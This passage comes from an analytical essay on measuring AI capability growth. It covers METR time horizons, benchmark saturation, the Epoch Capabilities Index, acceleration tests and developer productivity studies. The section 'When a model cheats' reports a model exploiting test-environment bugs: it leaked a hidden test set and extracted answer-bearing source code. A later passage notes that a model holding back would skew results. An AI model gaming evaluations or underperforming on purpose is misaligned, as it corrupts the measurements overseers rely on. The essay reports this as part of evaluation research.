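| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

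From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In METR's January data, it doubled every 131 days counting from 2023 and every 89 days counting from 2024. Some of that difference comes from the choice of tasks. The older task set gives a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, and switching to the new set lowered one GPT-4 version's horizon by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

METR often corrects misreadings of its time horizons. An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do everything an employee does in a day. The people METR times are closer to new hires or freelancers, who lack the background that regular staff have, and the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.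 The 50% success rate is an average across tasks that can vary widely in difficulty for the agent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Running out of hard tasks

An ordinary test saturates when the best scores cluster near the maximum. Lee's example is MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score higher. A time horizon has no maximum, but the estimate becomes very uncertain when a model solves most of the longest tasks, because it depends on extrapolating to the task length at which the model would start to fail.

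Suppose a test has 20 eight-hour tasks and nothing longer, and a model solves 16 of them. Its odds are 4 to 1, so with k at 1 its horizon is 32 hours. Solving one task fewer would make it 24 hours, and solving one more would make it 45. If k is 0.6, as for Opus 4.5, the same 16 successes give a horizon of about 80 hours. The eight-hour results alone provide no way to choose between 32 and 80. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

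The January version of METR's task suite has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. Only five tasks in the whole suite take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026) points out that Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of the 82 tasks under four minutes, so those tasks give almost no information about the task length at which its success falls to 50%.

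Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers could take weeks off work to do it. A METR employee replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat* said that money isn't the only obstacle. METR and Epoch AI built a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, but models seem to have partly saturated it before it was finished. In one task, Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch AI believed would take an engineer weeks.

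### How long people really take

The human times are themselves estimates. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to see how much this matters. METR averages only the successful human attempts. Including the failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR suspects that its human times are too long, which would make the horizons too high, because its contractors know less about the task than someone who does such work every day.

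The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. But an error that gets larger with task length would change the growth rate. For example, ErnestScribbler says METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, though he could not test this. The human times would then be too short for the tasks that matter most for recent models, and METR would be understating the growth.

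### When a model cheats

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test set. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

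| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Each treatment relies on an assumption about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, although it may have just found a quicker way. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it never showed. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. This is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

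METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so part of the cheating rate may result from the test's design. A stricter environment would help, but a more capable model is likely to be better at finding the remaining gaps.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

A test that a program can score needs clear instructions and a definite right answer, and much research has neither. METR rated its tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. Second Thoughts reports an average of 3.2 for the longer tasks in the original study and no task above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15. Companies can also train their models on the kinds of work that are easy to score. *How to game the METR plot* observes that most of the longer tasks in an earlier version involved cybersecurity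 or machine-learning engineering, both of which OpenAI has openly targeted in training. Such training can raise a company's horizon on METR's chart faster than its models' general research ability, even if the company isn't trying to improve its position on the chart.

OpenAI's records allow a rough comparison with real work. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. With k set at 1 and the middle of each range used as the task length, both March figures imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the October figures imply two and a half to three hours. The October horizon is far below the 16 hours or more that METR estimates for Mythos Preview, but the growth since March implies a doubling time of about four months,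 close to recent estimates of METR's trend.

Part of the gap in level arises because the same task takes different people different amounts of time. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take METR's contractor a day or more, because the contractor would first have to learn the codebase. Agents' success rates also vary widely among OpenAI tasks of the same length. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

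Naam draws a harsher conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, so the gap is widening. His finding and the four-month doubling could both be right. To get from 50% to 80% success, an agent has to stop failing at fairly short tasks, and some of those failures may come from vague requests or researchers changing their minds, which a better model would do little to fix.

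### Agent software and faulty questions

A model needs software that gives it tools and returns the results of its commands, and weak software can make the model look less capable than it is. When METR switched from its own software to a system built by AISI, o3's horizon on the same tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Most of these differences are well within the confidence intervals. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* first said that METR underrated models by not using Claude Code and Codex, the companies' own coding agents, but withdrew the claim because METR had tried both and found no significant difference. Commenters were surprised, since other coding tests show large differences between agents. The result may well be specific to METR's tasks.

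Faulty questions can do more damage, as SWE-bench Verified shows. This benchmark has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent changes the code to solve each problem, and hidden tests check whether the change works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model could therefore lose points for correct code and gain them by remembering an answer, and among the highest-scoring models these effects can outweigh any difference in skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

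Work that people would reject can also pass the hidden tests. METR's *Notes* (2026) report that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing changes by recent AI agents. METR also had to fix its own tasks. For the January version, it removed 15 of the original 170 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring was wrong.

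### METR's newer tasks

In November 2026 METR extended its time-horizon tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title of their write-up that model capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding.

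In one of the new tasks, which is close to METR's own research, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, but how far behind people this puts the models depends on how many human designs the same staff would reject. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks address the complaint that tests leave out judgment, but they are less convenient than the earlier ones because people have to assess the designs, and the times people need for the longest tasks are estimates.

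### Ruling abilities out and comparing models

Many of these flaws make models look more capable than they would be in real research, so failure is more informative than success. If an agent can't finish a tidy eight-hour task with clear instructions and automatic feedback, it is unlikely to manage a messy project that takes months. METR reasoned in a similar way about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, so even the top of the interval was less than one working day. This was in line with the existing trend, and METR considered the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5. The argument requires testers to get the model's best work, since poor agent software or a model that holds back would also produce failures.

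Comparisons between models can be reliable even when errors make the individual figures unreliable. All the models attempt the same tasks, so a task that is too easy, or an overestimate of how long it takes people, affects all their results. For this reason, the METR employee who replied to *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argued that differences between models are generally significant even where their intervals overlap.

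Both uses stop working soon after the tasks become saturated. By February 2026, METR described its expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated". In June it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based that conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, because it couldn't rely on a horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours.

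## Combined capability scores and changes in their slope

Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to show whether progress has sped up over several years, so measuring this requires combining many benchmarks into one scale. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score estimated from all its benchmark results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

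### One scale from many benchmarks

Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons, with a score of 50% where C equals D. But METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, while the index infers difficulty from the models' scores.

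Suppose two benchmarks both have a steepness of 0.1. On the easier one, an old model scores 50% and a newer model scores 90%. The odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1, which puts the newer model ln(9)/0.1, or about 22 points, above the old one. On the harder benchmark, the newer model scores 20% and the newest model scores 80%. The odds rise 16-fold, which adds about 28 points. The newest model is therefore about 50 points above the oldest, even though they were not tested on the same benchmark.

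Nobody knows the steepness or difficulty in advance, so a program fits every capability, difficulty and steepness together. This works only if enough models have taken several of the same benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where the curve is steep enough to be informative.

The fit determines the relative distances between models but not the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the expected scores, and neither does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every α. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

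### What one point means

One point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Its effect on a test score depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but α is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. Near the middle of the curve, one point of capability adds about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

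According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. A 10-point rise is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point rise roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a one-point rise would correspond to a horizon about 15% longer.

Score differences of a point or less are rarely worth discussing. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1, but the 90% interval for each is almost six points wide. Scores also change when Epoch AI refits them with new results. Gemini 3 Pro's score was 154.0 in one edition and 153.1 in a later one.

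Equal distances on the scale may not represent equal amounts of progress. *General capability*, a forum critique, compares the index to IQ, where the size of the intervals also depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. This matters a good deal for measuring acceleration, because assuming a differently shaped curve could stretch the upper part of the scale and make a straight line of progress bend upward, even though the AI systems were the same.

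A single number also hides differences in skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. Comparing models with people is harder still. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and barely beat guessing on expert science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking fits both. A top score also doesn't show that a model can do an employee's job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

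### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code to make its own version of the ECI, called AECI. According to a third-party summary titled *Epoch AI*, AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so an AECI score isn't comparable with the same number on the ECI.

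In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that AECI contains more coding and multi-step work, while maths has more influence on the upper end of the public index. If so, AECI is closer both to the skills that matter for the development loop and to the skills that Anthropic trains its models for. Outsiders cannot inspect most of its benchmarks.

Todd also relays a claim that Anthropic anchored its scale incorrectly, by giving 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June version. The October version scores about 4 points higher on Epoch AI's scale. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, it stretched roughly 16 of Epoch AI's points into 20, which makes its yearly growth rates about a quarter too high compared with Epoch AI's. The ratio of two AECI growth rates would still be right, because the stretching affects both equally.

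### Dividing one slope by another

The usual test for acceleration is to fit one line to the scores before some date and another to the scores after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one. Suppose a company's best score rises from 120 to 150 over two years and then reaches 164 six months later. The slopes are 15 and 28 points a year, so the ratio is about 1.9.

A single new model determines the second slope in this example, so small changes can affect the ratio a lot. If that model had scored 3 points lower, the ratio would be about 1.5. If it had still scored 164 but come out two months later, the ratio would be 1.4. If the earlier period used for comparison were one in which scores rose 8 points a year, the original slope of 28 points a year would give a ratio of 3.5.

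Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies the test to the whole industry. Epoch AI took the 17 models from December 2021 to December 2025 that set a new record on release, tried 5,000 possible break dates, and fitted two lines that met at each one. The best fit had a break on 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. The 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. So the evidence for some acceleration is fairly good, but the size and timing of the acceleration are much less certain.

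Earlier, Ho and colleagues had found a ratio of 1.95 with a break in the same month. They also ran the test on invented data in which progress never sped up, and it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed, a positive result should raise that to only about 40%, even if the test never misses a real doubling. The researchers therefore recommend the test as a prompt for further investigation.

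Other measures also support a break in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each predicted later scores. The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks all showed acceleration. An index made from WeirdML did not, but it had only about a year of data from before the break. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that showed acceleration come mostly from programming and maths, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

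Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described those three measures best. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. In Epoch AI's later figures, the record rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others, a ratio of about 2.3. The reasoning line also starts nearly 5 points above the other. A test that requires its two lines to meet cannot represent this sudden step, so part of the step shows up as a steeper slope.

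### The same scores with different dates

Since reasoning models arrived, the public record score has risen steadily, by about 14 points a year on the September 2026 data. The slope test can still show either a second acceleration in these scores or none. The table uses a straight line between the first and last record scores of each period.

| Baseline period | Later period | Points a year, before and after | Ratio |
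|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (Sept 2024) to GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 14.8 and 14.9 | 1.0 |
| o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro (Oct 2025) | GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | 12.8 and 18.2 | 1.4 |
| o1 (Dec 2024) to GPT-5 Pro | GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | 9.5 and 18.2 | 1.9 |
| o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro | GPT-5 Pro to 1 Sept 2026, with no new record after Fable 5 | 12.8 and 13.5 | 1.1 |

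Moving the break by two months raises the ratio from 1.0 to 1.4 because the baseline then includes the flat stretch from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro, which scored only 0.3 points higher. Starting from o1 instead of o1-mini leaves out a 6-point rise in three months, which lowers the baseline further. The last row includes the nearly three months in which no model beat Fable 5. A line through record-setting models does not reflect such a wait until a model sets the next record.

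Fitting lines to all the record models in each period, instead of joining the endpoints, still gives ratios of about 1.4 for the second row and 1.8 for the third. The ratio of 1.9 is poor evidence of acceleration because it doesn't hold for every reasonable choice of dates.

### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic reported a much larger change in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two ratios from the system card. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth on AECI rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The growth rates before the break are almost identical, but the second ratio is much larger because its later line covers little more than the jump to Mythos Preview.

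The same article estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At the old rate, those 8 points would have taken six months, but Anthropic announced the models two months apart. That is about 48 points a year, though, so either the estimated scores are off or Anthropic used different dates. Todd adds that Mythos Preview was not yet fully released when Anthropic announced it. Allowing another month would lower the rate to about 32 points a year, twice the old rate.

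Some of the jump was probably Anthropic catching up with its competitors. On Epoch AI's public index, Opus 4.5 was about 4 points below the industry trend when it came out, and Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below. Todd reports outside estimates that Mythos Preview's AECI score is equivalent to about 161 on the public scale, though he has heard this is slightly too high. The industry trend for that week was 159.6, so Mythos Preview was close to the industry trend even though it was far above Anthropic's own.

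Another possible explanation is a larger training run. Todd notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. A company can make progress sooner with one such leap, but it can't keep multiplying its computing power at that rate. However, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites a speculative estimate of the computing power behind Mythos Preview that roughly matches the industry's long-run trend.

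Anthropic wrote in the system card that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It based this on interviews with the people responsible, who said that the earlier generation of AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic said it couldn't publish the details because they would reveal the advance, but it gave outside reviewers more information.

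The interviews are decent evidence about where the main idea came from, since the people who had it would probably remember whether a model suggested it. They are weaker evidence about speed, because a researcher might truthfully call the advance human even if agents had helped them reach it sooner by fixing broken experiments and preparing data for months beforehand. The statement also covers only the gains that Anthropic could identify. Todd's estimate supports the statement, though. He thinks AI help multiplied the overall pace of progress by about 1.2, which is far too little to explain six months of progress in two.

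Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, and its score was back on the earlier trend. This shows that one high score does not necessarily change the pace of progress in later models, but nine days is too short for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to Opus 4.7's development.

### Later ratios and unreleased models

Later system cards covered more models. Zvi reports a speed-up of "at least" 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Both are well below 4.28, but a ratio that holds over many months is harder to attribute to one unusual model. Because 1.5 is only a lower limit, the higher second figure isn't evidence of a further speed-up.

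Zvi says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Including recent internal models makes that argument much harder to defend and raises the estimate to about 1.9, the figure METR reached in its assessment of Anthropic.

Unreleased models are worth including because they are the ones a company uses for its research, but mixing completion dates with release dates can create a false acceleration. Suppose a company finishes training a model every six months, each scoring 7.5 points higher than the last, and releases each one three months after finishing it. The true rate is 15 points a year. If an analyst uses release dates for the older models and the completion date for the newest, the last gap shrinks from six months to three, and the rate over that gap appears to be 30 points a year, which gives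 a ratio of 2 between the new slope and the old one.

Using completion dates for every model would avoid this error. But companies rarely publish them, so outsiders usually have to use release dates, which also shift for reasons unrelated to research, such as longer safety testing or a rival's launch. A change in the delay between completion and release can therefore look like a change in the pace of progress.

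### Slopes and causes

Even a perfectly measured slope would not show why progress sped up. Around the time of the 2024 break, companies used more reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power on each answer, and trained them to reason at length. AI help with research probably played little part, since the original GPT-4, released a year earlier, had a time horizon of less than four minutes. Progress can evidently become nearly twice as fast without an appreciable development loop.

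Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effect of computing power from that of better methods. They compared models from the same family, which a company had trained in the same way at different sizes, to see how much capability extra computing power adds. On their original scale, the highest score to date rose by about 0.55 units a year. They estimate that better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year if training compute had stayed the same, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. Methods could therefore account for between about a fifth and nine tenths of the rise. That share would still have to be divided among the researchers, the chips they ran experiments on, and the AI that helped them.

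A steady slope is equally ambiguous. Steady progress on the index already requires rapidly growing inputs. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that Anthropic's spending on computing power is rising fourfold a year. If ideas are also getting harder to find, the line should flatten unless something offsets this.

Suppose people working without AI would add 15 points to the index this year, 13 next year and 11 the year after, as the easier improvements run out. AI help adds nothing this year, 2 points next year and 4 the year after. The index rises by 15 points every year and the slope test gives a ratio of exactly 1, even though progress in the third year would be more than a quarter slower without AI.

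## Productivity trials, staff surveys and code counts

To estimate how much AI contributes to faster progress, researchers have to measure uplift, meaning how much more productive AI makes the people who use it. The most trustworthy method is a randomised trial, which randomly assigns people to work with or without AI. Such trials have become hard to run as the tools have improved, so most recent estimates come from surveying staff or counting the code they produce.

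### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The best-known trial tested AI tools from the first half of 2025, which are now several generations old. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which was run at METR with 16 experienced open-source developers. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had over a million lines of code.

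Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't inflate the result by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

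The developers in METR's trial completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A 20% cut would be an uplift of 1.25, but the measured uplift was about 0.84. Economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR asked to predict the result were further off, forecasting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

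Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more prompting, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, which makes sense, since an expert in a mature codebase has less to gain from an assistant whose suggestions don't reflect the project's unwritten rules. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

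The finding about self-assessment may last longer. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without. Yet they got the direction of AI's effect wrong, even after weeks of using it.

### The tasks missing from the second trial

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

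| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new estimates suggest that AI sped developers up, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than estimated, because much of the work that AI helps with most was missing from the trial.

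Taking part in METR's trial meant giving up AI on about half of one's tasks, and more developers than before refused to join on those terms. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Those who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to refuse.

Those who joined then chose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Leaving out even a few such tasks can greatly reduce the measured saving. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total time in half, from 80 hours to 40. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, METR sees a fall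 from 40 hours to 36, a saving of only 10%.

More tasks dropped out after they were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers give up on tasks that turn out to be slow without AI, the measured average time for that group is too short. The time records also became less reliable, because developers worked on other things while an agent handled a task.

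Refusals and withheld tasks both make AI look less useful, so METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound. It adds that these problems affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. The bound covers only time saved on given tasks, not the value of the work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes more confidently that recent models cause "material acceleration". That is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning about the missing tasks and conversations with developers than on the measured times.

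The new developers saved less time than the returning developers, even though they came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, where the first trial suggested gains would be larger. This could be chance, or the new developers may have withheld more of the tasks best suited to AI.

Randomising whole developers instead of tasks would stop people from withholding tasks selectively. But half the participants would then have to give up AI entirely, and METR expects even more developers would refuse to take part.

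### What staff say about their own output

Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with AI as without it. The poll avoids these problems because nobody had to stop using AI, but Anthropic concedes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the biases involved.

The most obvious problem is the lack of a comparison group. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated their uplift from AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 estimated, 0.84 measured), even on tasks they had just finished. An error of the same size would bring Anthropic's 4 down to about 2.7, but there's no particular reason to expect the same error from different people using different tools.

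Respondents may also count work that they would never have done by hand. For example, a researcher might spend five hours of a ten-hour day on core research that AI doesn't speed up, and the other five directing agents that build dashboards. Building the dashboards by hand would take 35 hours, so the whole day's work would take 40 hours without AI, and the researcher can truthfully report a speedup factor of 4. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the dashboards and spent all ten hours on core research. If the dashboards aren't worth much, the day's output is hardly more valuable than it would have been without AI.

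Anthropic tried to exclude this by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. That may not be enough, since a researcher can stay on the same project and still add dashboards to it. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposes measuring serial labour acceleration instead. This is how much faster everyone at the company would have to work, in meetings and at the whiteboard as well as at the keyboard, for the company to be just as productive without AI. He thinks it very unlikely that the figure for Anthropic is 4, and guesses that it is about 1.55.

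Staff may also feel pressure to look productive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines of code, but its employees were rating their own company's product, and someone who reports a low figure might appear to be using it badly.

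METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April 2026 and tried to separate speed from value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR intended two of the value questions to yield about the same answer, but they didn't. Only about 2% of the people it contacted by email replied, so the sample may over-represent AI enthusiasts.

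Some details of the survey suggest that even the value figures are too high. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of 10 or more. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Respondents also estimated their uplift in March 2025 at 1.3, around the time AI was slowing down the developers in METR's first trial, although the two groups did different work.

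Agents' transcripts offer a partial check, because they record what people delegated. METR (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven of its technical staff on tasks done with Claude Code in January 2026. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift, because they cover only the tasks people gave to the agent, and doing those tasks ten times as fast doesn't create ten times as much value.

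### Shares and volumes of code

Code counts don't depend on what anyone remembers or imagines. Anthropic could attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into its main codebase in May 2026. The company says this figure is conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

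The number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was 8 times as high. Claude's share of the code doesn't show how much the total has grown. Its share would be 80% if it had taken over four fifths of the code engineers used to write, with no change in the total. The share would be the same if engineers had kept writing as much as before and Claude had added four times that amount, making the total five times as large.

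Anthropic calls the 8-fold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The figure is also an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few people who run many agents can raise it. Code quality may not have fallen, at least recently. Many of the company's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, although they don't all agree.

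*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review before the changes become part of the codebase. By the end of the period studied, 17% of merged pull requests showed signs of AI-written code. Outsiders can't detect AI use that leaves no sign, so the true share is presumably higher. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, whether or not the code showed signs of AI use.

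### From pull requests to releases

A company that sets a target for output gives its staff a reason to inflate the count. One study examined a mid-sized software company that set such a target. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their monthly count of merged pull requests within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The monthly count reached roughly double its starting level in April 2026, the tenth month.

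The researchers had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes stable differences between people, as well as changes that affected the whole company at once. Simply comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early adopters had been far more productive to begin with.

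Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, doubling after about nine months. With strict controls for month-to-month changes, output reached 1.5 times its original level. The researchers are confident that AI raised output but not about how much, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

Much of the gain seems to be real work. The pull requests got larger, and more of them contained new features and bug fixes. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. Developers didn't undo or repair merged changes any more often than before, but this is less reassuring because people were checking the code less closely. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated reviews covered more of them than human reviews did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without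 comment.

Almost all the gains were in newer codebases. This fits METR's first trial, in which experts worked more slowly on large, mature projects when they used AI, and it may be one reason studies of AI and productivity disagree so much.

More pull requests don't necessarily lead to more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) analysed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. Autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan reports that developers who used AI started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the versions meant for users. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate rise in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no rise in total usage.

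They attribute the gap to the human work between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and at zero it can't do so at all. A standard formula for combining two equally important inputs is

output = (½a^r + ½h^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

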